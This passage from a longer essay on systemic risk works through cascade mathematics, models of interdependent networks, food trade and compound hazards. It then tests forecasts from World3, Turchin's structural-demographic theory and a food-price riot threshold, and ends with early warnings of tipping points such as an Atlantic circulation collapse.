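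Jacquet and colleagues then shuffled the webs to find out why. Real food webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the team replaced this pattern with a more even spread, the webs became much less stable, and the more complex ones became the least stable, as May had predicted. Breaking the link between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator had a similar but smaller result.

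The two studies differ on some details. In Allesina and Tang's mathematics, a large share of weak interactions makes a predator–prey web less stable, whereas Jacquet and colleagues found that it was the most important stabilising feature. They suggest that the strong effect they found is explained by the size of their webs, which had between 6 and 54 species. The mathematics assumes very large systems, but in webs this small a few strongly linked species could dominate the whole web.

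Other models add more exceptions. *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2020) finds that some large networks are almost guaranteed to be stable when a few parts have very many links, though other kinds remain impossible to stabilise. *Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* models animals that adapt what they eat, and finds that stability can fall as connections increase, or rise and then fall, depending partly on network size.

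*Disorder-promoted stability* (2026) supports the systemic side. It finds that differences among the parts of a network, even random ones, can make the network more stable. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. If the finding applies to economies, the loss of diversity that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe could matter more than the growing number of connections.

Food webs also offer only limited reassurance about the global economy, because the ones ecologists study are those that lasted. Ecosystems with a dangerous arrangement of links have presumably lost species over a very long time until they reached a safer one. The global economy is much younger, and there is only one. May's condition therefore describes what to expect from a system that has not yet gone through this kind of selection, and nobody knows how much of it the economy has gone through.

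### How far a failure spreads

May's condition is about small disturbances, but a catastrophe would involve large ones. Here the useful number is R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea when they count how many people each patient infects. One failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected size of the cascade, including the first failure, is

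1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, a cascade has an average of 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is above 1, the average has no limit, and any single failure has some chance of starting a cascade that grows until little is left to fail.

An increase in R matters much more when R is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the average cascade from 2 failures to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 takes it from 10 to 20. A system can therefore gain connections for years with hardly any visible effect and then deteriorate quickly. Anyone who claims that a stable-looking system could deteriorate in this way should be able to give a value for R.

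More links can raise or lower R. R falls only if each partner's chance of failing shrinks by a larger factor than the number of partners grows. Suppose each failing bank has two partners, and each partner has a 40% chance of failing as a result. R is 0.8, and the average cascade has 5 banks. If each bank has ten partners instead, each partner bears a smaller part of the loss and is less likely to fail. If the chance drops to 4%, R falls to 0.4 and the average cascade has fewer than 2 banks. If it drops only to 9%, R rises to 0.9 and the average cascade has 10 banks.

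### Networks that depend on each other

The best-known result suggesting that interconnection makes large failures more likely comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). The paper models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one particular computer, and each computer depends on one particular station. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. When some stations fail, the computers that depend on them fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main body of their network, so they fail, and so do the stations that depend on them. The process repeats until nothing else is cut off.

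The pair is far more fragile than either network would be alone. A single random network keeps a working main body as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average, but the pair needs about 2.45. If the average is four, a single network survives until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses at about 39%. The collapse is also abrupt, with the share of nodes still working dropping from about 31% to almost none at that point.

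Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, protect a single network against random failures but make two interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. Hubs hold a single network together, and a random failure is unlikely to hit one. When two networks are interdependent, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

These failures are severe partly because links between the two networks can only do harm in the model, which leaves out any way for a computer to help a power station in trouble.

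*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) presents a model in which links between two grids can make large failures less likely. Load builds up at random points on a grid, a little at a time. A point that receives more than it can hold passes its load on to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. A second grid can absorb some of the excess. When the share of points with a link to the other grid rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would overload more than half of the first grid fell by about 70%.

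Adding still more links made large cascades more common again. The second grid sent overflow back more often, and each new link increased the load the grids could hold, so there was more to release when a cascade started. Across both grids, the largest cascades grew even while each owner was protecting its own grid. Each owner sensibly adds links until its own risk is lowest, but nobody is responsible for the combined risk. Of all these models, this one comes closest to the tied ladders, and its result comes from a mechanism rather than an invented probability.

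Sandpile cascades follow a power law, in which the chance of a cascade of exactly *n* failures is proportional to *n* to the power of −3/2, so a cascade at least 100 times as large is only about 10 times as rare. If crises in the global economy behaved like this, moderate ones would be a warning of much worse ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the sandpile model provides little evidence about it.

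Unlike sand, electric current takes other routes when a power line fails, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included this rerouting in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They added a communications network with almost the same layout and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. Then they varied how many power nodes were linked to the communications network, under different assumptions about what the links do.

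| Version of the model | What a link does | Safest share of nodes to link |
|---|---|---|
| Topological, similar to Buldyrev and colleagues' | Spreads failures between the networks | None |
| Ideal smart grid | Lets operators control the node; batteries keep communications running | All |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Lets operators control the node, but communications may lose power when the grid does | All |
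| Vulnerable smart grid | Lets operators control the node, but the node shuts down at once if its communications fail | None |

In the two middle versions, operators could see which lines were overloaded and quickly reduce supply or demand before more of them failed. That benefit outweighed the extra ways for failures to spread. In the published paper, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues criticise earlier models for ignoring such new functions. They consider the vulnerable version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid that weakness.

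More realistic modelling did not always lower the estimated risk. When Korkali and colleagues modelled the power grid on its own, it was more vulnerable than in a simple contagion model.

These results all come from simulations and mathematics, and they are compatible. A link is dangerous if it makes one thing's survival depend on another's, and useful if it shares a burden or lets someone intervene. It is difficult to decide which model the world resembles. Central banks can lend to a failing bank within hours, which is a little like the control centre in the Polish model. Nobody has the same power over governments that stop exporting grain. So it would be a mistake to apply one view of interconnection to finance, food and electricity alike.

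### What trade does to a bad harvest

Food trade matters most to the systemic argument because most ways a moderate shock could cause mass death involve hunger. Cascade Institute (2025) includes industrial food production, with its long trade routes, in its account of global stresses.

A small calculation shows both sides of the problem. Suppose ten countries each grow a tenth of the world's food. Every year, each country has an independent 10% chance of losing 30% of its harvest. People go hungry if they lose more than 10% of their usual food.

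Without trade, each country goes hungry one year in ten. With trade, the countries share their food, so each failed harvest reduces every country's supply by 3%. Hunger then requires at least four failures in the same year, which has a probability of about 1.3%. Trade therefore makes hunger almost eight times less likely for each country. But when hunger does occur, all ten countries go hungry at once, and the annual probability of that rises from 1 in 10 billion without trade to about 1.3% with it.

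The totals depend on two assumptions, and relaxing them has opposite effects on the argument. One is that countries keep sharing. In 2008, several countries banned food exports. If the six countries with good harvests in this example did the same, the four with bad harvests would lose the full 30% and go hungry, but the crisis would not spread to all ten.

The other assumption is that harvests fail independently. A volcanic winter could reduce all ten harvests by 30%, and every country would then go hungry with or without trade. If losses varied, trade could still save lives by moving food from countries that lost 20% to countries that lost 40%. It could also cause deaths if countries had stopped growing some crops because they expected to import them.

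This suggests that trade is most dangerous when a shock is large enough to exhaust the world's spare food but not so large that every region would have failed without trade. The example can't show how many people such a shock could kill, because it treats any shortfall of more than a tenth of a region's food as the same outcome, whether the result is high prices or famine. Estimating deaths would require data on actual stocks, crops and government behaviour.

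### When catastrophes coincide

Crises can combine through cascades, but separate hazards can also strike at the same time. ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, suggests in *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* that a combination of threats may be the greatest danger.

Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring this decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If the first raises the probability of the second to 20%, the chance of both is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. That is twenty times higher, but only a fifth of each hazard's 1% chance. This supports Ord's doubt about double catastrophes, because even when two hazards are strongly connected, both occurring is less likely than either one occurring.

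The combination can still account for most of the existential risk if it is bad enough. Suppose either hazard alone has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse, both together have a 10% chance, and each hazard's overall probability stays at 1%.

| | Risk from one hazard alone | Risk from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazards | 1.98% × 1% ≈ 0.020% | 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 0.021% |
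| First raises second to 20% | 1.6% × 1% = 0.016% | 0.2% × 10% = 0.020% | 0.036% |

An analyst who ignored the combination would miss about a twentieth of the total if the hazards were independent, but more than half if they were connected. The 20% and 10% are hypothetical, and the table's second row looks alarming only because both are high. If two hazards together were only twice as likely to cause collapse as one alone, the total would be 0.02% in either row.

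People often confuse the two numbers. ALLFED describes how COVID-19 reached parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia during one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns kept workers at home while locusts ate crops, and ALLFED says the two together strained food supplies far more than either might have alone. This is evidence that hazards can worsen each other's damage (the 10%), but not that one hazard makes another more likely (the 20%), because the virus didn't cause the locust outbreak.

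### What fifty years of national records show

If the world is heading into a polycrisis, in which crises in several systems are causally linked, one might expect shocks to coincide more and more often. Louis Delannoy and colleagues checked this in *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (2025), using data on 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They combined six datasets, sorted the shocks into six categories (climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict), and counted every pair of different types of shock that hit the same country in the same year. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and an epidemic in 1991 would add three pairs.

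The number of pairs rose worldwide between 1970 and 2000, then fell in most regions and levelled off in the Middle East and Africa. Asia had the highest peak, at almost 1.75% of the theoretical maximum, which would mean every country suffering every type of shock every year. The other regions peaked at between 0.5% and 1%. Delannoy and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the common assumption that shocks are steadily becoming more numerous and more likely to coincide.

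The finding weakens the claim that polycrisis is an established trend, but the records are too uneven to disprove it. The main disaster database became more systematic around 2000, so some of the earlier rise may come from better reporting. Delannoy and colleagues think the change may also explain why the rise stopped. Poorer countries report less than rich ones. The figures for failures in crops, livestock and fisheries end in 2013, which removes some possible pairs from the last six years.

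Better reporting increases the number of recorded coincidences between shocks faster than the number of recorded shocks. Suppose a country records each of ten types of shock in 10% of years, independently of the rest. Ten types make 45 possible pairs, and each pair coincides in 1% of years, so the country records an average of 0.45 pairs a year. If officials had been missing half the shocks and start to record them all, each type appears in 20% of years and each pair in 4%, which makes an average of 1.8 pairs a year. Recorded coincidences quadruple, even though shocks are no more frequent.

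A count of pairs therefore has to be compared with the number expected by chance. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, calls the clustering of shocks statistically significant and "a warning signal". In the study, Delannoy and colleagues report how often pairs occur and say that coincidence doesn't imply causation. Terrorist attacks appear in all three of the most frequent pairs, with civil conflict, floods and currency crises. But they are also the most frequently recorded shock, as Delannoy and colleagues note, so they would appear in many pairs even if they had nothing to do with floods. An early version of the paper had "interconnections" in its title, which the published version replaced with the more accurate "co-occurrences".

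The count also treats all shocks as equally serious, so a plane crash counts as much as a banking collapse. Delannoy and colleagues left out deaths and costs because the figures were inconsistent. They also looked for pairs of shocks only within one country, so their method can miss the long-distance connections that systemic researchers consider most important. For example, it would not link a drought in Australia to the riots it contributed to on other continents in 2008.

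One could correct part of this with the same data by dividing the number of coincidences for each pair of shocks by the number expected from how often each type occurs in that country and period. A ratio of 1 means the shocks are independent. If the ratio rose from 1.2 in the 1970s to 3 in the 2010s, shocks really would be clustering more. Missing records matter much less here, because failing to record half of each type reduces the actual and expected coincidences by the same proportion. The ratio would still be misleading if officials noticed and recorded more of the other shocks during a crisis.

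### A measurement that would settle it

Even a rising ratio wouldn't show that one crisis causes another, because a single drought can ruin harvests in two countries that never trade. To find out whether interconnection makes large failures more likely, researchers need to separate the failures that start cascades from the failures that cascades cause.

Export bans would be a good place to start, since governments announce them and usually give reasons. Suppose that in one food crisis 40 governments restrict exports, 10 because of their own harvests and 30 in response to restrictions elsewhere. The formula for the size of a cascade, turned round, gives an estimate of R:

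R = 1 − (failures that started by themselves ÷ all failures) = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75

Researchers could make the same estimate for earlier crises, when countries traded less, and for crops with denser or sparser trade networks. Some governments would have mixed motives, and others would misstate theirs. As a check, researchers could compare countries that trade with each other but have different weather with countries that have similar weather but hardly trade. Trade is spreading the bans if they occur mainly in the first group, and shared weather is causing them if they occur mainly in the second.

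R isn't enough by itself, because links can also prevent failures from starting. The number that matters is the frequency of large cascades:

large cascades per year = failures that start per year × share of them that grow large

Suppose closer trade reduces the number of initial failures from 10 a year to 2, but raises the share that spread to more than 20 countries from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Large cascades then become twice as frequent, rising from one a century to two. If the share rises only to 1 in 250, closer trade makes both large and small failures rarer. In this example, the two sides of the dispute disagree about whether the share is above or below 1 in 200.

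## How have forecasts from system-level models fared?

Some researchers have used models of whole societies, or of the whole world, to make forecasts that are now old enough to check. A correct forecast is weak evidence for a model if a much simpler method, which forecasters call a baseline model, would have produced it too. For example, tomorrow's weather is often like today's, so a weather service has to be more accurate than a forecast of no change to be useful. A forecast also has to rule something out, and some of the best-known ones ruled out very little.

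### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built World2, a computer model of the world economy, and described it in *World Dynamics* (1971). *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) dates the start of global modelling to this work. Donella Meadows and her colleagues then built a more detailed model, World3, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

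World3 tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down like water in a bath. The main ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. The computer starts in 1900 and repeatedly works out how much flows into and out of each stock, until it reaches 2100. For capital, the rule is

capital next year = capital this year + investment − wear and tear

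Feedbacks connect the stocks. Industry supplies farms with fertiliser and machinery, and more food supports more people. But industry produces pollution, which damages crops. Growth also uses up the best ores and oilfields, so extracting the rest takes an increasing share of the world's capital.

Suppose the world has 100 units of capital, which produce 30 units of output a year. People invest a third of the output, or 10 units, while 7 units of old capital wear out, so capital grows by 3. Later, mines and wells tie up 40% of the capital. Output for everything else falls to 18 and investment to 6, but 7 units still wear out, so capital begins to shrink.

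In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, people make no major changes to their behaviour, and resource depletion causes a collapse. Industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century and then falls steeply, and population starts to fall later. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. There is no collapse in the "stabilised world" run, in which people deliberately limit births and industrial growth from 1975. Meadows and colleagues presented the runs as tendencies of the system rather than exact predictions. Their main claim was that growth could not continue to 2100 without such limits, which nobody could check for decades.

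The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier model, World2, in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data. For example, more food per person raises the model's birth rate if nothing else changes, whereas birth rates had fallen in countries that grew rich. Nordhaus also objected that the model left out technological progress and substitution. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more, recycle it or use something else. The collapse disappeared when he changed such assumptions. Forrester and two colleagues replied that he had compared a single link in the model with data that reflected many links at once. That is a reasonable defence of the birth rates, but it doesn't answer the objection about substitution. World3 has more realistic birth rates but also lacks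 prices.

Later researchers compared World3's projections with observed data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the stabilised world run or a run with rapid technological progress. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and one more run. Her data most closely matched the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit data up to 2022. Their version still collapses, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

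*Towards a Cybernetic Foundation* reports that data since 1972 support the key features of the predictions. The data do support the predicted growth, but the collapse was always due later. Agreement with early data does little to distinguish model runs that diverge late. Suppose two runs put industrial output in 2020 at 100 and 103, and the typical error in such comparisons is 5. A measurement of exactly 100 favours the first run by odds of only 1.2 to 1. If the runs give 70 and 130 for 2040, one measurement with the same typical error will leave almost no doubt about which run fits better.

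The stabilised world scenario diverges early, and it clearly doesn't fit the data. But this shows only that people didn't adopt the policies it assumes, which everybody already knew.

A straight-line extrapolation would have done about as well as World3 on some variables, such as population. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and was adding roughly 75 million a year. Growth at that constant rate gives 5.95 billion for 2000 and 7.45 billion for 2020, and the actual figures were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. Because the straight line is never off by more than about 5%, matching population over those fifty years is little evidence that a model is good. Correctly predicting when growth stops would be stronger evidence.

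The standard run has done badly at predicting when industrial output would start to fall. Turner wrote in 2014 that output per person in this run begins falling at around 2015, but by United Nations figures, manufacturing output per person was about a sixth higher in 2023 than in 2015. A defender can switch to the run with doubled resources, and there are good reasons to think the original figure for resources was too low. But Meadows and colleagues published runs that end in collapse, decline and stability, so if people may choose a run after seeing the data, at least one will probably fit. Nebel and colleagues have made the model easier to test by moving its peaks to the near future. If industrial output per person is still rising in 2040, their version will be hard to rescue with another small adjustment.

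### Turchin's forecast of political instability

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to mathematical history, made a much shorter-term forecast. In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, he wrote that the next decade was likely to be "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe".

He based it on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain early modern revolutions. The theory separates slow pressures from sudden triggers, as Lawrence and colleagues do in their account of the polycrisis. Nobody can predict the trigger, such as a police killing, but a researcher can measure the pressure. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula:

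political stress = mass mobilisation × elite mobilisation × state fiscal distress

Each factor combines several measurements:

- **Mass mobilisation** rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, when more people live in cities, and when more of them are in their twenties.
- **Elite mobilisation** rises when elite incomes fall relative to GDP per person, and when there are more members of the elite for each government post.
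- **State fiscal distress** is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

The model multiplies the factors together, so if each rises by 20%, political stress rises by 73%. The factors also affect one another. When wages lag behind the economy, employers and investors keep more of what it produces, and more people can join the elite. These newcomers compete for a limited number of positions, and the losers may turn against the government. Turchin calls this elite overproduction.

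The forecast would have been wrong if calm had continued, which was a real possibility in 2010. Turchin and Korotayev point out that violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and that the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a book on the decline of violence. But the letter didn't specify how much unrest would increase, so any clear rise would have counted as success.

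Unrest did rise. Turchin and Korotayev counted demonstrations and riots of about 100 people or more in an international database that ends in 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the pattern was the same in Britain. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s.

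This is better than World3's record, but there are several reasons for caution. Turchin and Korotayev checked the database against an independent one and found similar trends, but only for 1920 to 2010, so they didn't check the later rise that was forecast. The forecast for western Europe was made without a finished model. Korotayev and three colleagues published one for Britain only in 2017, and nobody had calculated the theory's variables for France, Italy or Spain, so the rise in those countries barely tests the theory. The five countries may also have moved together because they had all been through the same financial crisis. Turchin and Korotayev say that such closely connected countries are not independent cases.

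Outsiders can't fully check how the forecast was made, either. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020), Turchin says he had a complete computer model in early 2010 but published the details later because the letter had to be very short. The stress index that he and Korotayev plot uses data up to 2011.

American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so a baseline that added fifty years to the last peak would have given the same forecast as the model, a peak around 2020. Extending the trend of the previous decades would have failed, because the trend was downwards. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, analysed 1,590 violent events and found two main oscillations, a fifty-year cycle and a much longer one. He and Korotayev left the fifty-year cycle out of their model and warned against forecasting by counting the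 years since the last outbreak. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon after the letter appeared, summarised it as an argument from a predictable fifty-year cycle.

The cycle is not a very good theory, because it rests on three peaks and there was none around 1820, when it would have predicted one. But both methods predicted more unrest around 2020, so the rise doesn't favour either. If the cycle is right, violence should subside in the late 2020s, as it did in the 1970s, whereas Turchin and Korotayev's model predicts that outbreaks should continue until wages rise, competition within the elite eases and the government's finances improve.

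Turchin made the forecast more precise in January 2017, after several people had challenged him to. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he predicted more than 100 deadly events and more than 5 deaths per million people in five years. He stated more plainly than most people who write about whole societies what would prove his theory wrong. If violence did not exceed "these thresholds" by 2025, he wrote, the theory was wrong.

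In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (2026), Turchin reports that the latest five-year period had just passed 100 events and calls the prediction fulfilled, but he doesn't mention deaths. The second threshold was 5 deaths per million, which is about 1,700 deaths among 340 million Americans, or about 17 per event if there were just over 100. Hardly any attacks in America in those years killed that many people, so the death rate almost certainly fell far short of the threshold. When he chose this measure in 2017, Turchin already knew two good reasons to distrust it. He warned that one very deadly event could distort the death rate, and that modern medicine saves people who would once have died of gunshot wounds.

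The 100 events are also less impressive than they look. In a comment under the 2017 post, Mike Alexander compared Turchin's database with a list of mass shootings and estimated that rampage attacks alone were already occurring at a rate of about 70 every five years. Extending the trend in mass shootings would therefore have reached most of the threshold without a theory of wages or elites. Turchin notes in his 2026 article that violence started by individuals now dominates the count. This needs explaining because his theory is mainly about groups, and he discusses possible reasons in a separate article.

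Comparisons with the past support the same conclusion. In 2017, Turchin expected the 2020s to be worse than the years around 1970, and perhaps as bad as the 1920s. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence*, a 2026 commentary, says today's violence is well below that of America's worst periods but resembles how those periods began.

The theory has also had little outside testing. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 35 works on it and found that 16 apply it to a case but only two were designed to test it. One is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast. The other, by Georgescu, found conditions that limit how well the theory applies to industrial societies. Most of the applications report that the theory fits, without explaining what a poor fit would have looked like.

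Turchin now plans to publish forecasts for twelve more countries. These could be a much better test of the theory, especially if it implies that some of the countries will stay calm. A fifty-year cycle taken from American history makes no predictions for most of the twelve, so it couldn't match those forecasts by luck.

### A food price that starts riots

Turchin and Korotayev leave world food prices out of their index. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), of the New England Complex Systems Institute, made them the main variable in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*. Using the monthly food price index of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), they found that food riots had clustered in 2008 and early 2011, when the index was above 210.

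They reasoned that people in poor, food-importing countries put up with a bad government while it provides basic security. When food becomes too expensive, that security disappears and people have little left to lose, so almost any incident can start an uprising. The protesters then raise their other complaints, which hides the original cause.

Lagi and colleagues forecast persistent and increasing unrest around the world if food prices stayed above the threshold. They also forecast that, even without another sudden peak, the underlying trend in prices would cross the threshold in July 2012, or in 2013 after correction for inflation. Their model would be undermined if prices stayed high for years without much unrest, or if food riots became common while prices were low.

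Forecasts from system-level models had some early success. On 13 December 2010, complexity researchers sent the American government a report warning of unrest caused by food prices. Four days later a Tunisian street seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and the Arab Spring began. The report is evidence that they gave a real warning beforehand, though they don't claim to have named Tunisia or the month.

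Their statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. They put the probability that the riots fell above the 210 threshold by chance at less than 1 in 10 million. But they chose that threshold after seeing when the riots happened, and the riots of 2008 were hardly independent of one another. Their more cautious test treats all the unrest in North Africa and the Middle East as a single event, and puts the probability that it coincided with high prices by chance at just under 6%. They also explain five riots at lower prices individually, attributing those in Burundi, Somalia and India to local conditions and calling those in Mauritania and Mozambique early signs of the coming peak.

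Checking the threshold against later years requires a conversion. Lagi and colleagues used an index in which the average for 2002–2004 was 100, a base that the FAO had adopted in 2009. The FAO now uses 2014–2016, and it widened the range of prices in July 2020, so there is no exact equivalent of 210. The year 2014 gives a rough one. On the new base it averaged 115.0, according to *FAO Food Price Index*, an online table. On the old base the index was 208.1 in February 2014 and 192.6 in November, as the news agency MercoPress reported at the time. So 210 is now somewhere between

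210 × 115.0 ÷ 208.1 ≈ 116 and 210 × 115.0 ÷ 192.6 ≈ 125

| Period | Index (2014–2016 = 100) | Compared with a threshold of 116–125 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 117.5 | At the threshold |
| 2011 | 131.9 | Above |
| 2012 | 122.8 | At the threshold |
| 2013 | 120.1 | At the threshold |
| 2014 | 115.0 | Just below |
| 2015–2020 | 91.9 to 98.1 | Far below |
| 2021 | 125.7 | Just above |
| March 2022 | 159.3 | Far above |
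| February 2023 | 129.8 | Above |

The forecast of a rising trend failed. Prices stayed near the threshold in 2012 and 2013, then fell by about a fifth between 2014 and 2015. Lagi and colleagues had fitted a cubic curve to seven years of prices and extended it, which is risky because an elaborate curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. They said that the forecast depended on circumstances and that governments could change the outcome. But MercoPress attributed part of the fall to large supplies, record stocks and cheaper oil, which suggests that ordinary damping feedback caused much of it.

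Mass protests also took place when food prices were low, including in Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Algeria and Hong Kong in 2019, mostly over other issues. These protests don't refute Lagi and colleagues, who claimed that high food prices cause unrest but not that they are its only cause. Sudan's uprising is harder to reconcile with their model because it began in December 2018, when the world index was far below the threshold. Bread had tripled in price in one Sudanese city by then, so the price that mattered was the local one.

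The 2022 food price peak was the best test so far, because prices went well above anything in the original data. Naomi Hossain and Jeffrey Hallock counted more than 12,000 protests about food, fuel and the cost of living, in almost 150 countries, in the year to October 2022. Sri Lanka's president fled in July. But no wave of revolutions followed, even though Egypt and Tunisia depended heavily on wheat from the Black Sea, where Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted exports. Both governments subsidised bread, which is a plausible explanation, and Lagi and colleagues had already noted in 2011 that some countries avoided trouble by controlling prices. But the threshold would then apply only to countries without effective price controls, and someone would have to list those countries before the next peak to test it.

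It also matters whether the threshold is corrected for inflation, and Lagi and colleagues gave both versions. American consumer prices rose by about 30% between 2011 and 2022, which would lift a threshold of 120 to 156. The index exceeded the corrected threshold for only a few months in 2022. It has been near or above the uncorrected one for most of the time since 2021, as the averages for 2023 and 2024 were also above 120. If riots were rare in 2024, that would be strong evidence against the uncorrected threshold but very weak evidence against the corrected one.

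A natural baseline is that unrest becomes gradually more likely as food prices rise, with no threshold. The economist Marc Bellemare studied monthly data from 1990 to 2011 and found that rising food prices led to more unrest, but volatile prices did not. His result supports the causal link that Lagi and colleagues propose, but it also explains the riots of 2008, 2011 and 2022 without a threshold of 210. To show that the threshold adds anything, researchers would need to find a sudden jump in riots when prices cross it, and prices have crossed it too few times for that.

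### Early warnings of tipping points

The forecasts so far depend on knowing which variables matter. Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing much about the system, by watching how it recovers from small disturbances.

Think again of a ball in a valley. If the sides are steep, the ball quickly rolls back after a push. If the valley becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and just before the valley disappears it hardly returns at all. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Let λ be the recovery rate, σ the strength of the random pushes that the system constantly receives, and Δt the time between measurements. For small disturbances,

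variance = σ² ÷ (2λ)

lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

Variance measures how widely the system fluctuates. Lag-one autocorrelation measures how closely each observation resembles the one before, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect one. Both rise as λ falls. With σ = 1 and one measurement a year, they change as follows:

| Recovery rate λ | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
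| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 |

This prediction has held up in an experiment. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a small lake in Michigan until the predators reorganised its food web. They left a nearby lake alone for comparison, because any signal caused by the weather should have appeared in both. In 2011 they reported that warning signs had appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

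However, false alarms are easy to produce. If the random pushes become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as ever. Autocorrelation doesn't change in that case, so researchers usually look for a rise in both. But if the pushes become more persistent, as when mild winters come in longer runs, both can rise in a safe system.

Warnings can also fail to appear, because a large enough push can send the ball out of a steep valley with no slowing down beforehand. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that early work defined resilience by the size of a system's basin of attraction, which is the whole valley in this picture. The recovery rate, like May's stability condition, applies only to small disturbances near the bottom. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen reported finding no warning signs in Greenland's ice before the abrupt warmings of the last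 ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered the changes. Other researchers have since found signs of slowing down in the same ice by looking only at fast fluctuations, so the dispute continues.

Warning methods have performed worse on lakes outside experiments than on the one in Michigan. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested many of these methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few changes of the kind that slowing down should precede, and most of the indicators did no better than chance.

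Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained in 2012 that the historical evidence can look better than it is because researchers often test a method on systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated a system whose resilience never declined, then kept only the runs in which random pushes happened to make it collapse. Those runs often contained apparent warnings, because a system about to collapse by chance has usually been drifting in one direction for a while.

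They compared this with the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a lawyer confuses the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Suppose 10 lakes in 1,000 are approaching a tipping point. A method detects 80% of them and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. It will issue 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its warnings are right. A researcher who studied only lakes that had collapsed would find the 80% detection rate but miss the false alarms.

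### Will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The most disputed use of these methods concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, carrying a great deal of heat towards Europe, then cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The circulation sustains itself by bringing salt north, which makes the water dense enough to sink. If meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, less water sinks, and the weaker flow brings less salt north. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder and shift the tropical rains that many farmers depend on.

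In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published a forecast of when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, and calculated when λ, their model's control parameter, would reach its tipping point at zero. Their best estimate was about 2057, with a 95% confidence range of 2025 to 2095. They assumed emissions would continue much as before.

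In the kind of tipping point they assumed, λ² falls in a straight line if the pressure on the system rises steadily. If λ² falls from 1 to 0.5 over fifty years, it will reach zero in another fifty. But if the true value after fifty years is 0.7, the remaining time is about 117 years, and if it is 0.3, only about 21. A moderate error in measuring λ therefore makes a large difference to the predicted date. The measurement also becomes harder as the danger grows. If disturbances take ten years to fade, fifty annual observations contain only a few independent ones.

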